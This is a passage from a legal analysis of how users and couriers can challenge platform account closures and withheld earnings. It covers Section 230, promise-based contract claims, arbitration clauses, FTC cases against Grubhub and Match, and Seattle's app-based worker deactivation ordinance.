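Repealing Section 230 wouldn't remove every obstacle to suing a platform. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms moderate content. It sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a platform expresses itself when it chooses which posts to include in a feed and how to arrange them, much as a newspaper editor does. It added that a state can't override those choices merely to achieve a better balance of views.

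A court order requiring Facebook to restore a political page could conflict with that principle. The judge in Ligon's case dismissed the suit on other grounds, so he or she didn't need to decide whether it would.

The Court's reasoning did not cover some automated systems, including feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Justice Barrett wondered in a separate opinion whether a company still expresses its own views when it hands moderation to an AI tool. Closing a courier's account over a fraud score is less like editing than moderation is and conveys little of anyone's opinions, so the First Amendment should be a weaker defence there.

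The First Amendment also allows courts to enforce promises. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court let a man sue newspapers that had promised him anonymity and then printed his name.

### When the platform has made a promise

The best way past Section 230 is to sue over a specific promise the platform made. In the leading example, *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had posted nude photographs of her in fake profiles, and Yahoo told her it would remove the profiles but didn't. The Ninth Circuit let her sue over the broken promise, though not over Yahoo's carelessness in leaving the profiles up.

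*King v. Facebook* and *Berenson v. Twitter* show how specific the promise has to be. King complained that Facebook had closed her account despite a general commitment to act in good faith. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2023 that this commitment was too vague to count as such a promise. Twitter had given Alex Berenson, a writer critical of Covid-19 vaccines, "specific and direct" assurances about whether his posts broke its new rules. In 2022 a federal judge let his contract claim proceed. The parties settled, and Twitter restored his account.

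*Calise* concerned advertisements that Meta had left up. Christopher Calise paid for a car-engine kit that never arrived, and Anastasia Groschen received a toy that looked nothing like its picture. They alleged that Meta knowingly profited from scams despite a promise in its terms to act against them. Judge Nelson's opinion for the Ninth Circuit set out two questions for such claims:

- Where does the company's duty come from? If it comes from an agreement, or from some role other than publishing, Section 230 doesn't apply.
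- What would the duty make the company do? If it would have to monitor other people's content or face liability, Section 230 applies.

The claims based on Meta's promise survived, but the negligence, unjust-enrichment and unfair-competition claims failed because they would have required Meta to vet advertisements even if it had never promised to.

In September 2025 the trial judge found that Meta's terms contained an enforceable promise to "take appropriate action". According to Goldman's *Court Fetishizes Facebook's TOS Statement That It Takes "Appropriate" Content Moderation Actions*, the judge also refused to apply Meta's liability cap because it was so low that nobody would bother to sue. That reasoning could help users who face the $100 caps in other companies' terms.

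Meta has appealed, and the case was before the Ninth Circuit again in August 2026. Meta says it described a general monitoring policy and promised nothing. In Tech Justice Law's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Calise v. Meta* (2026), consumer groups reply that Meta wrote that it "will" act and gave examples of how, and they want the court to apply ordinary contract law to those words. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, objected in its *Proposed Amicus Curiae Brief in Support of Defendant's Motion to Certify Order* (2025) that the trial judge's ruling would make the law unclear for its members. Meta did use the language of commitment, but the word "appropriate" gives a judge little to measure its conduct against.

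Promises about procedure are easier to measure, although judges disagree about whether Section 230 covers them. The judge in Ligon's case held that giving notice and hearing appeals aren't publishing. On the same day, another judge in the same court applied Section 230 to similar claims by Andrew and Tristan Tate, the online personalities, over six Instagram accounts. The first ruling is more persuasive because a company can explain a decision without changing it. Goldman prefers the second, since a platform owes a notice only after deciding not to publish.

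Neither plaintiff could identify a promise that Meta had broken. At the hearing, the Tates' lawyer fell silent for long stretches while he scrolled through documents looking for one. Users who lost access to hacked Facebook accounts had similar trouble in January 2026. MLex's *Claims Meta illegally failed to help hacked Facebook users given weight* (2026) reported that Judge William Orrick said Meta's terms didn't "definitively preclude" their claims. He still dismissed the claims, with permission to try again, because the users hadn't shown which promises Meta broke, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Claims in Hacked Facebook Account Class Lawsuit* (2026).

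The choice of court matters too. Goldman points out in *When It Comes to Section 230, the Ninth Circuit is a Chaos* that California's state courts have repeatedly applied Section 230 to contract claims. A user with a good promise to rely on may therefore do better in federal court.

### Money the platform is holding

Section 230 gives platforms little protection in disputes about money. A duty to pay for finished work comes from the contract, and the company can meet it without reading or removing anyone's posts. Ligon argued that his $653 bought him a right to publication, and lost. A refund claim would have had a better chance if Meta had kept money for advertisements it never ran.

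The courier could bring three kinds of claim for the $640:

- **Breach of contract.** The courier made the deliveries, the company agreed to pay for them, and it hasn't. The company then has to point to a term that lets it keep the money.
- **Breach of the duty of good faith.** If the contract allows a hold while the company investigates, the courier can argue that the company must actually investigate and then decide. A term that plainly allows the company to keep the money would defeat this claim.
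- **Conversion.** This is the civil counterpart of theft, and it can bring punitive damages. It requires a specific sum that belongs to the person suing. In *Voris v. Lampert* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to allow it for unpaid wages, so it may not suit a courier. It suits a seller better, because a marketplace collects the seller's money from buyers.

A person can also challenge the forfeiture term. Courts may refuse to enforce a term that works as a penalty, with no reasonable relation to the company's loss. If one suspicious delivery worth $8 lets the platform keep $640, the company has to explain why it kept the other $632. The person can make this argument without proving the fraud score wrong.

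Google's AdSense programme pays websites to display advertisements. In *Free Range Content v. Google*, a case of this kind filed in 2014, website owners complained that Google had closed their accounts for alleged violations and kept earnings it already owed them. Google settled the class action for $11 million in 2018. The settlement doesn't show how many of Google's accusations were false, but people with modest claims recovered money without each having to disprove an accusation.

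An arbitration clause can prevent a class action. In *Evans v. PayPal* (2022), customers said that the payment company had frozen their accounts and taken the balances, including about $27,000 from Lena Evans. They too wanted a class action, but the same judge who had handled the AdSense case sent them to individual arbitration.

If the 9,900 honest couriers in the earlier example sued together for $640 each, with a 40% chance of winning and lawyers taking a third of the award, each could expect about $171 for almost no effort. On the earlier figures, a courier who arbitrated alone with the same chance would expect to lose $594, so few would file. The clause and its waiver would therefore cost the group about $1.7 million in expected awards. A challenge to the forfeiture term would suit a class action best, because it raises the same question for everyone.

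### What open court adds

A company that loses on Section 230 generally can't appeal immediately, whereas it can after losing a motion to compel arbitration. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Judge Nguyen (2026) dismissed Meta's attempt at an immediate appeal on 10 August 2026. The privacy group EPIC explains that this matters because companies try hard to avoid discovery, when they must hand over internal documents. A trial judge can still authorise an early appeal, as happened in *Calise*.

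In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants used that access to challenge software that Workday sells to employers for screening applicants. Derek Mobley alleges that the software's AI recommendations discriminated by race, age and disability. Four other applicants over 40 say that they applied for hundreds of jobs through the system and that employers rejected them almost every time without an interview.

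In May 2025 the Northern District of California preliminarily approved a collective action, a group case that people join by opting in, on the age claim. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, Judge Rita Lin reasoned that common evidence can show whether the system disadvantages people over 40, even if employers gave its recommendations different weight. An arbitrator with one applicant's file would struggle to determine this, since a single rejection can't show a pattern.

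The rulings are also public, so other applicants can cite them. Workday argued that the federal age-discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral falls harder on one group. Two federal appeals courts had taken that view, HR Dive reports, but Lin rejected it. On 22 June 2026 she also let claims under California's discrimination law continue because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from that state, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. By 6 July she had refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The case was then more than three years old, and no court had decided whether the software discriminates.

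The applicants' side caused some of the delay. In January 2026 Judge Lin (2026) criticised "troubling delays" in their evidence gathering and cancelled the deadline for seeking class certification. HR Dive reported that Workday had also objected to giving applicants a list of its customers, so in 2025 Lin told it to give an employer list to an administrator.

Open court also has limits as a source of evidence. The applicants asked for Workday's bias-testing data, which might have been the most useful evidence in the case. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge denied the request, finding that attorney-client privilege covered the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it and used the results. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes the order. A platform that tests its fraud model's accuracy through its lawyers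 could try to withhold the test data in the same way, in court or in arbitration.

### How closely judges should look

In *A Contractual Approach To Social Media Governance*, Mills argues that courts have protected platforms too much. Mills reasons that users give platforms their data and attention in exchange for the service, and that platforms owe them their best efforts in return, including fairness and diligence in moderation. Mills also contends that Section 230 was meant to block tort claims, such as libel, and that platforms shouldn't be able to misrepresent the service they sell.

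Mills proposes a "platform judgment rule" to keep judges from running the platforms. It resembles the business judgment rule in company law, under which courts leave directors' decisions alone if the directors were informed, honest and free of conflicts. The rule would protect a platform as long as it moderated in good faith, on adequate information and without bias. Judges could still examine how a system works and correct individual errors in extreme cases. They would prefer court orders to damages unless the platform had acted in bad faith.

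Under such a rule, a platform that banned a user after a careful but mistaken review would win. A platform that relied only on a score and then offered an appeal link that didn't work would have trouble showing that it was informed.

Goldman's objection to the *Calise* ruling applies here too. If anyone but the platform decides what counts as appropriate moderation, judges end up second-guessing editorial decisions, which Section 230 exists to prevent. He also doubts that procedural rights would help the people they are meant for. His impression is that right-wing plaintiffs bring a disproportionate share of these suits, and he worries that people who already have power would use new rights the most. He says he hasn't tested this against data.

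The objection is strongest for posts, where judges would have to assess the platform's view of what is hateful or misleading. It is much weaker for a payout hold, because deciding whether a company owes $640 is ordinary work for a court. Deferring to the company about the hold would also favour a party that keeps the money if it wins.

### Where the clause is the main barrier

| Decision | Likely result in court without a clause | What the clause costs the user |
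|---|---|---|
| Removed post or social media ban | The platform usually wins on Section 230 or its terms | Little |
| Ban or inaction that broke a specific promise | The claim may proceed, as in *Berenson* and *Calise* | A public ruling and perhaps a class action |
| Courier's account closed under a sole-discretion term | A contract claim for lost income usually fails | Little on that claim |
| Closure or rejection that was allegedly discriminatory | The claim can proceed to discovery if the facts support it | Shared evidence, a group case and public rulings |
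| Payout hold | The contract claim is often good | The group claim that makes a small sum worth pursuing |

The main barrier to recovering the $700 a week is therefore the company's right to close the account at its discretion, which would remain even if the arbitration clause were struck out. For the $640, the main barriers are the clause and its class-action waiver, unless the courier uses the small-claims exception that many contracts include.

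## Asking a regulator to act

An arbitration clause binds the people and companies that agreed to it. A government agency that enforces consumer or employment law hasn't agreed to the clause, so it can take a platform to court over its treatment of users who couldn't bring the same case themselves. It costs the courier nothing to ask an agency to do this, but the agency decides whether to act.

### Why the clause doesn't bind an agency

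The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *EEOC v. Waffle House, Inc.* (2002). In his application to the restaurant chain, Eric Baker agreed to arbitrate any dispute about his job. He started work as a grill operator in August 1994 and had a seizure at work sixteen days later. The company soon dismissed him. He complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. The agency sued in its own name, asking for back pay, reinstatement and damages for Baker, as well as an order against the company's practices.

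The appeals court let the EEOC seek the order, which would serve the public, but not money for Baker, because he had agreed to arbitrate such claims. The Supreme Court rejected this, six to three. Justice Stevens wrote that the FAA doesn't mention enforcement by public agencies and that "a contract cannot bind a nonparty". Once someone files a discrimination charge, the statute gives the agency control of the case, so Baker's agreement couldn't limit what it asked for.

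Justice Thomas argued in dissent that the EEOC shouldn't be able to do for an employee what he had agreed not to do for himself. He feared that the ruling would leave such agreements with almost no force. Stevens replied, citing the agency's own figures, that in the 2000 fiscal year it received 79,896 charges, found reasonable cause in 8,248 and filed 291 lawsuits, or about one for every 275 charges. The small number of lawsuits is a good reply to Thomas, but it is discouraging for anyone hoping that the agency will take up their case.

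Baker could still have limited what the EEOC recovered, for example by accepting a settlement. A courier who settles in a mass arbitration may likewise leave less for an agency to recover later. The Court didn't decide what effect an earlier arbitration award would have.

Federal job-discrimination law covers employees, so the EEOC can do little for couriers whom the law treats as contractors. The FTC is more likely to help. Like the EEOC, it has its own statutory power to sue and hasn't signed the platform's contract, so the reasoning in *Waffle House* applies to it.

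### What counts as unfair or deceptive

The FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the FTC's policy statement on deception, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably about something likely to affect their decisions. Failing to perform a promised service can qualify, so a platform that advertises human review of every account closure and doesn't provide it would risk a deception case.

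Unfairness doesn't require a false statement. In a 1980 letter to two senators, the FTC (1980) set out three conditions, which Congress later wrote into the statute:

- The practice causes substantial injury.
- Consumers couldn't reasonably have avoided the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

A small harm to many people can be substantial, so the $640 withheld from each of 9,900 honest couriers would probably meet the first condition. A platform might argue that the second is not met because the couriers could have gone to arbitration. But according to a footnote in the letter, private legal action may be too expensive for individuals. A courier claiming only the $640 would spend more on arbitration than the claim was worth.

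The third condition is harder to meet. The system in the earlier example also stopped 9,000 fraudsters, and the FTC counts the cost of any remedy, including extra paperwork, so the agency would struggle to show that the platform had set its threshold too low. It could more easily challenge a platform's refusal to hear from people after the system flags them, because an appeal helps the honest ones while the company keeps most of the benefit of catching fraud.

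The FTC once read its power more broadly. In the letter, it recalled finding that a mail-order firm had acted unfairly by suing customers in courts that were unreasonably hard for them to reach, a conclusion it drew by analogy with constitutional due process. According to a 2003 FTC speech, the agency's use of "public policy" in the 1970s alarmed Congress, and a 1994 law confirmed the cost-benefit test. Public policy can now support a finding of unfairness but can't be its main basis. A case against a clause that sends users to a distant forum would have to prove the injury.

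### Grubhub's blocked accounts

In December 2024 the FTC and the state of Illinois sued the delivery company Grubhub over several practices, including its treatment of customers with gift cards. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024), Grubhub often treated it as suspicious when someone suddenly loaded a large balance or when a new customer paid by gift card. Many of these customers were ill or grieving, and friends had sent them the cards so they wouldn't have to cook.

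Grubhub blocked customers' accounts without telling them. They could still log in, browse menus and put together an order, but the company rejected or cancelled everything they ordered. Some were told to contact the restaurant. Others assumed that their gift card was faulty and loaded another, which Grubhub allowed although it would freeze the new money too. It also kept charging blocked customers for Grubhub+, its subscription service.

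Customer service couldn't fix the problem. According to a 2022 internal document, Grubhub didn't tell its agents about the blocks. Agents promised that the fraud team would call within 24 to 48 hours, but it rarely did. A woman who had received over $6,000 in gift cards after her son's death contacted the company three times without success. Grubhub also forbade agents to detach a gift card from a blocked account, so customers couldn't move the money elsewhere.

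More than 97% of the diners Grubhub blocked in one month of 2021 were never unblocked. In June 2022, nearly 7,000 diners reported blocks and contacted customer service more than 11,000 times. Some of the blocked accounts may have held stolen cards, so the 97% isn't an error rate. But the FTC argued that honest customers can usually prove who they are if the company lets them, and that Grubhub gave them no way to do so. Grubhub also kept blocked diners' money, so it had little financial reason to find its mistakes.

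Grubhub settled without admitting the allegations, and no court tested the evidence. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), the company "categorically" denied the allegations and said many were wrong, misleading or out of date.

### What the Grubhub order requires

A federal judge signed the settlement on 31 December 2024. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2024) sets rules for any consumer account that holds stored value, such as a gift card. The rules cover all five parts of contestability, though some only partly.

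| Part | What Grubhub must do | What the order leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Tell the customer at the moment of the block, on the platform and by email, text or similar means | Accounts with no stored value |
| Reasons | Explain the reason, the effect on gift-card money and how to challenge the block | The score and the data behind it |
| A chance to answer | Offer an immediate way to dispute the block, upload documents and reach a live agent | Any hearing before the block starts |
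| Review | Examine the dispute and send written findings within 48 hours | A requirement that a person decide, and any outside appeal |
| Remedy | Lift a mistaken block within 12 hours and restore the full balance | Compensation for time or trouble |

The deadlines are the strongest part of the order. A diner with a $640 balance who disputes a block and wins must have the money back within 60 hours. The Amazon shopper in the earlier example, with the same balance, had to wait 60 days before arbitration could start. If Grubhub misses any step, it must refund the whole remaining balance, which gives it a reason to keep to the timetable.

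Review is the weakest part. The live agent may have no authority to lift a block, and Grubhub could satisfy the 48-hour rule by running the same software again and writing up the result. The order doesn't define when a block is "appropriate". If Grubhub upholds a block on time and gives its reasons, these rules don't require it to return the balance.

The FTC and Illinois can check whether Grubhub complies with the order by demanding records, interviewing employees and posing as customers. A diner who hears nothing within 48 hours can report this to them, but generally can't enforce the order personally.

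The order doesn't mention deactivation. Its rules on delivery workers cover what Grubhub says about their pay, since the FTC also accused the company of advertising hourly earnings that few drivers reached. The order therefore guarantees a customer with a $20 gift card a way to dispute a block, but gives nothing comparable to a Grubhub courier with $640 in held earnings.

The judgment was for $140 million, but Grubhub couldn't pay that much, so the court suspended most of it and the company paid the FTC $24.8 million. In August 2026 the FTC began sending 640,038 payments totalling more than $23.8 million, an average of about $37. Restaurant Dive reported that the FTC's announcements didn't make clear how it had divided the money between drivers and diners. Some people probably received much more than the average, but $37 would cover little of the loss for somebody who lost hundreds of dollars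 in gift cards.

The Grubhub case was a favourable one for recovering money. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the provision the FTC had long used to win refunds in court allows only orders to stop a practice. The agency can still win money where a company breaks certain laws or rules, and it accused Grubhub of breaking two, on subscriptions and on impersonating businesses. Illinois could also ask for repayment under state law. If a platform's only offence were an unfair account block, the FTC would have to take a slower route to refunds.

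The FTC has recovered couriers' withheld money before. In 2021 Amazon agreed to pay more than $61.7 million over FTC allegations that it had kept part of the tips customers gave Flex drivers. The FTC treated this as deception because Amazon had allegedly promised drivers all of their tips. A case over the courier's $640 would be similar if the platform had promised to pay for every completed delivery.

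### Match Group's closed accounts

Match Group, which owns Match.com and other dating services, closed the accounts of subscribers who disputed a charge with their bank and lost, and it kept the money. Inside Privacy adds that it deleted their profiles even if they had time left on their subscriptions. Match's terms warned that it would give no refund in such cases, but the FTC alleged that the company had buried the warning in the fine print. A contract term that allows a closure is therefore not a complete defence to an unfairness claim, although it might defeat a customer's claim for breach of contract.

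The FTC sued Match in 2019, and the company agreed in 2025 to pay $14 million over this and other practices. A judge issued the order on 13 August 2025, according to ClassAction.org's *Owner of Match.com, OkCupid, Other Dating Sites Will Pay $14M*. Match admitted no liability, and its spokesperson told the Texas Lawbook that the sum was 5% of what the FTC had demanded.

The FTC's *Proposed Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) forbids Match from denying people services they have paid for because they filed, or threatened to file, a billing dispute with a bank, the police or a consumer agency. Match may still suspend the service while a dispute is pending, end it after a refund, or hide a profile until the user asks to make it visible again.

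This protects people who challenge a company through their bank, but it doesn't give notice or an appeal to users whom Match bans for other reasons. The order names 14 services, but not Match's best-known apps, Tinder and Hinge. An earlier FTC settlement with the maker of the game Fortnite has a similar term, which the FTC says stops the company from locking out players who dispute unauthorised charges.

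A rule of this kind would help couriers too, since they have a reason to stay quiet if they fear that complaining to a regulator will end any chance of reinstatement.

### The FTC and decisions about speech

In February 2025, under new leadership, the FTC sought public comment on platforms that restrict users because of their opinions. Its *Request for Public Comment Regarding Technology Platform Censorship* asked whether platforms had notified users of such decisions, explained them and offered a "meaningful opportunity to challenge or appeal". It also asked how long appeals took and how the decisions had affected people's ability to earn money. A footnote listed ride-sharing companies among the platforms covered.

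The inquiry asked good questions about contestability, but it covered only decisions based on a user's speech or affiliations, so a decision based on a fraud score would fall outside it. Gilman (2025) points out in *Antitrust at the Agencies* that a request for comment isn't a law-enforcement investigation.

A year later the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to Apple about reports that Apple News favoured left-wing sources. The FTC quoted his three theories of how this might break the law: Apple's choices might contradict its terms of service; they might contradict users' reasonable expectations, making it deceptive not to disclose them; or they might cause substantial injury that users can't avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Ferguson wrote that the FTC is not the "speech police", according to the Associated Press' *Trump’s FTC chief says he’s not the ‘speech police’* (2026). But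 his letter didn't identify any term that Apple had broken, as Ars Technica's *Trump FTC wants Apple News to promote more Fox News and Breitbart* (2026) noted.

The First Amendment is a serious obstacle to the third theory. *Moody v. NetChoice* limited state control of feeds, and the same limit applies to federal agencies. If the FTC called a news selection unfair because of its politics, it would be judging an editorial decision. The first theory is much safer, because the government can generally hold a company to a factual promise about its service. The second is safer than the third but riskier than the first, since almost any choice of articles will disappoint some reader's expectations.

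The FTC may test the first theory against YouTube. In August 2026 it was considering a lawsuit over the removal of users' videos (MediaPost, *FTC Mulls Crackdown On YouTube Content Moderation*, 2026). The FTC would claim that YouTube had misled users about its moderation rules, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *FTC May Sue YouTube Over Deceptive Content Moderation Bans* (Qureshi, 2026).

Critics also object to the FTC's motives. A June 2026 post on Techdirt's *andrew ferguson* page reported that a federal court had found an FTC investigation of a transgender health nonprofit unconstitutional, and that the agency sued the group a month later. Techdirt strongly opposes Ferguson, and the case didn't involve a platform. The case still matters to users who want better appeals, because a court that suspects the agency of punishing opinions may look harder at its other demands.

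### Attempts to change the contracts themselves

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tried to restrict the clauses directly. After its 2015 study of arbitration, it issued a rule in July 2017 that would have stopped banks, lenders and many payment companies from using arbitration clauses to block class actions. Companies could still have used individual arbitration, but they would have had to send the bureau records of those cases. The rule might have let customers like those in *Evans v. PayPal* sue as a group over frozen balances. It probably wouldn't have covered a delivery platform that only paid its own couriers.

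Opponents argued that class actions mainly enrich lawyers, citing the bureau's own study, in which people who received class payments got about $32 each. That is close to the $37 average in the Grubhub case, so small payments aren't limited to cases brought by private lawyers. Supporters replied that the threat of a class action also discourages companies from cheating many people out of small sums.

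Congress overturned the rule that autumn under the Congressional Review Act. Vice President Pence broke a 50–50 tie in the Senate, and President Trump signed the measure on 1 November 2017. Under the Act, the bureau can't issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law allows it.

In January 2025 the bureau proposed a different rule for consumer-finance contracts. It would have banned terms that waive people's legal rights, let a company change important terms on its own, or restrict lawful speech, such as negative reviews. Unlike the FTC staff's 2024 warning about quiet changes to data terms, the rule would have been binding. The bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025, after a change of administration.

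### Settlements on deactivation appeals

State attorneys general have won deactivated drivers a way to appeal through settlements with Uber and Lyft. In November 2023 New York's attorney general announced that Uber would pay $290 million and Lyft $38 million, mainly because they had deducted taxes and fees from drivers' pay that passengers should have covered. In June 2024 Massachusetts settled a lawsuit over drivers' employment status for $175 million, of which Uber owed $148 million. The settlements in both states also gave drivers minimum pay and paid sick leave.

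Neither case was mainly about deactivation. The states used claims over pay and employment status, which exposed the companies to large bills, to obtain an appeal process that no court had ordered. An individual driver in arbitration has no claim of similar size to bargain with. Massachusetts also gave something up, because its case ended without a ruling on whether drivers were employees.

An attorney general can secure an appeal procedure for every driver in a state, but its value depends on who hears the appeals and what evidence they see. The figures on reinstatement in New York conflict, so it is unclear how much the procedure helps drivers there. The settlements cover ride-hail drivers at two companies, so they wouldn't help the courier. Some cities also enforce their own deactivation laws.

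### Private suits on California's behalf

California's Private Attorneys General Act of 2004 lets an employee sue in the regulator's place for penalties that the state could have collected for violations of its labour code, including those against co-workers. Most of the money goes to the state. Because the claim belongs to the state, California's courts held that an employment contract can't waive the right to bring it.

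In *Viking River Cruises v. Moriana* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted part of that rule. A company couldn't make a worker give up these suits altogether, but the FAA let the company send the part about the worker's own treatment to individual arbitration. The Court also concluded that, under California law, a worker whose own claim had gone to arbitration had no standing to pursue the rest. This would have let companies end most of these suits with an ordinary arbitration clause.

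Justice Sotomayor pointed out that California's courts would have the last word on that question of state law, and the California Supreme Court decided it a year later in *Adolph v. Uber Technologies* (2023). Erik Adolph, who delivered food for Uber Eats, alleged that the company had wrongly classified him as a contractor and failed to repay his expenses. The court held that a worker sent to arbitration over his own claim can still pursue the claims about his co-workers in court. But if the arbitrator finds that the worker suffered no violation, for example because he wasn't an employee, and a court confirms that finding, he loses the right to continue for the others.

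The law is less useful for couriers than Adolph's victory suggests, because it applies only to employees and Proposition 22 now treats most app-based drivers in California as contractors. Closing an account over a wrong fraud score isn't in itself a labour-code violation either, although withholding an employee's earned wages can be.

### What a complaint can do for the courier

Complaints influence which cases agencies bring. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Distribution of Settlement Funds to Drivers and Customers* (2026) traces the state's Grubhub investigation to "dozens of consumer complaints", far fewer than the 7,000 diners who reported blocks to the company in a single month. Investigators can match a complaint with others if it gives dates, the wording of the notice, the amount withheld and the company's replies, which makes it more useful than a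 general protest. The courier could send it to both the FTC and the state attorney general, since their priorities may differ.

An agency can also obtain evidence that the courier can't. Investigators found an internal Grubhub record showing that 97% of blocked diners stayed blocked, which no single diner could have obtained. The resulting order changed the procedure for every customer with a gift card.

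But the agency represents the public, and the courier can't force it to investigate, can't appeal if it refuses and can't choose the settlement terms. Its priorities can change with an election, as the FTC's did between the Grubhub case and the censorship inquiry. Filing a complaint also doesn't normally pause the deadlines for an internal appeal, a small-claims case or arbitration, so the courier has to keep pursuing those. Grubhub's diners and drivers waited more than 19 months after the court order for their payments to start. In that time, a courier without other work would lose about $59,000.

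## Using city and state laws on worker deactivation

A company that has reserved sole discretion over accounts can usually defeat a courier's claim for lost income, whether a judge or an arbitrator hears it. Seattle and New York City have passed laws that take away much of that discretion. Under these laws, a company needs an acceptable reason to close a worker's account, and the worker can challenge the closure without showing a breach of contract. Couriers don't have to prove that they are employees to be covered.

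### Seattle's rules for closing an account

Seattle's App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance took effect on 1 January 2025. It covers platforms through which customers hire temporary workers, such as couriers and personal shoppers, but not ride-hail drivers. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*, a guide from the city's labour office, explains that even a temporary block counts as a deactivation. The Ninth Circuit's *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2026) includes the ordinance's main section as an appendix. In most cases the procedure works like this:

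1. The company gives workers a written policy that defines each violation clearly enough for them to avoid it. It must offer the policy in the worker's main language if it knows that language, and keep it accessible for three years after a deactivation.
2. If it suspects a violation, it carries out a fair and objective investigation. It must show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not, that the violation occurred.
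3. It applies the rule consistently and considers whether closing the account is proportionate, taking into account the worker's record.
4. It gives the worker 14 days' notice and access to the records that support the decision.
5. The worker has 90 days from the notice to challenge the decision inside the company.
6. The worker can sue once the company first responds, or 14 days after filing the challenge.

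The policy must also be "reasonably related" to the company's safe and efficient operations. The ordinance lists eight kinds of policy that fail this test, including closing accounts because workers reject offers, work too few hours, talk to the media or assert their legal rights. A company also can't close an account "based solely on a quantitative metric derived from aggregate customer ratings". The city adopted these limits partly because it thought algorithms were producing arbitrary closures and customers' ratings were likely to reflect racial bias.

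### What a fraud score can justify

The rule on customer ratings doesn't cover a fraud score based on location and login data. The ordinance's main section makes it harder for a company to rely on a score alone, though it doesn't ban automated decisions or require a person to conduct the investigation. A policy of closing accounts with high fraud scores wouldn't tell couriers what to avoid, so the company has to define the violation as conduct, such as marking an undelivered order as delivered. The score can then be evidence of that conduct.

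A flag may be weak evidence. At the error rates in the earlier example, a flag alone falls just short of a preponderance of the evidence. If the system wrongly flagged half as many honest couriers, a flag alone could meet that standard, but the company would still have to investigate, which protects honest couriers who were flagged.

The ordinance's exception for egregious misconduct also covers fraud, because it includes intentionally causing economic harm to a customer or the company. A courier accused of faking deliveries can therefore lose access immediately, and Uber tells couriers in *Seattle Deactivations* (2025) that the 14 days' notice doesn't apply. But the company must normally finish investigating within 14 days. If extraordinary circumstances delay the investigation, the company must explain the delay in writing and give an expected completion date.

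The exception for egregious misconduct is better read as changing only the timing of deactivation, since an investigation would have little purpose if the company didn't have to prove anything. A company might still argue that the first of two subsections also excuses it from proving the violation. That subsection allows immediate deactivation where a worker "has engaged in" egregious misconduct, while the next deals with allegations and lets the company act before completing its investigation.

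### Who can enforce the ordinance

Until 31 May 2027, the labour office can investigate a complaint about whether the company followed the required steps, but not about whether it had a permissible reason for the closure.

| Question | City labour office | Worker's own claim |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company give notice, records and a way to challenge the decision? | Since January 2025 | Yes |
| Did the company have a permissible reason? | From 1 June 2027 | Yes |
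| Could an arbitration clause send the case to an arbitrator? | No, because the city hasn't agreed to one | Probably, if the clause is valid and covers the dispute |

Until June 2027, then, a courier who wants a decision on the reason for the closure has to bring a claim that an arbitration clause would cover. The ordinance gives workers a right to sue, but that right alone doesn't override the FAA, which limits how far a city can restrict arbitration. A parcel courier may be exempt from the FAA, but a restaurant courier probably isn't.

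Arbitration under the ordinance would still be much better for the courier than arbitration under the contract alone. The arbitrator would have to consider whether the company had investigated fairly and proved a violation, so the company couldn't win simply by citing its sole-discretion clause.

### *Uber v. City of Seattle*

Uber sued shortly before the ordinance took effect, and the grocery platform Instacart joined the case. They challenged the requirements to give workers a written policy and to keep that policy reasonably related to safe and efficient operations, but not the ban on unwarranted deactivations itself. The trial judge refused to block the ordinance during the lawsuit, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that decision 2–1 on 4 March 2026.

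The companies argued that the city was violating the First Amendment by forcing them to publish a document and dictating its content. Judge Clifton, writing for the majority, held that the ordinance regulates the closing of accounts, which isn't a form of expression. He compared the ordinance to a ban on race discrimination in hiring, which may force an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only" but is still a law about hiring. The companies remain free to criticise the ordinance, even in the message that sets out their policy.

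The majority also concluded the ordinance would survive even if it regulated speech. Messages about the terms of temporary work are commercial speech, which gets less protection. A government can require a business to disclose facts about its service if the facts are uncontroversial, the rule serves a substantial public interest and the burden isn't excessive. The majority thought a single web page would satisfy the notice requirement.

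Judge Bennett dissented on the free-speech question. He argued that writing and publishing a policy is speech, and that the city can punish a company for failing to write and publish one even if the company never closes an account unfairly. A policy also expresses an opinion about how to balance safety against efficiency, and workers, customers and shareholders are likely to disagree about that. He would have sent the case back for the trial judge to apply the test for commercial speech.

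Bennett also argued that the ordinance forbids only publishing a policy that includes reasons unrelated to safety or efficiency, not closing accounts for those reasons. This is his least convincing point, because the company has to show that the worker violated its policy, and the policy has to be reasonable. Together, these two rules limit the grounds for closure.

His point about enforcement is stronger. Until June 2027 the city can fine companies over their written policies but not over the unwarranted account closures those policies are meant to prevent. The majority replied that workers can already sue over any violation. That is a good legal answer, but many of those claims may end up in private arbitration.

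All three judges rejected Uber and Instacart's argument that the ordinance was too vague. The companies said that "reasonable" gave them too little guidance and that the city's examples were contradictory. The judges answered that the word is common in law and that the examples make it clearer. The majority added that Seattle could sensibly give less weight to ratings in delivery work, because delivery customers, unlike ride-hail passengers, don't see how the worker drives.

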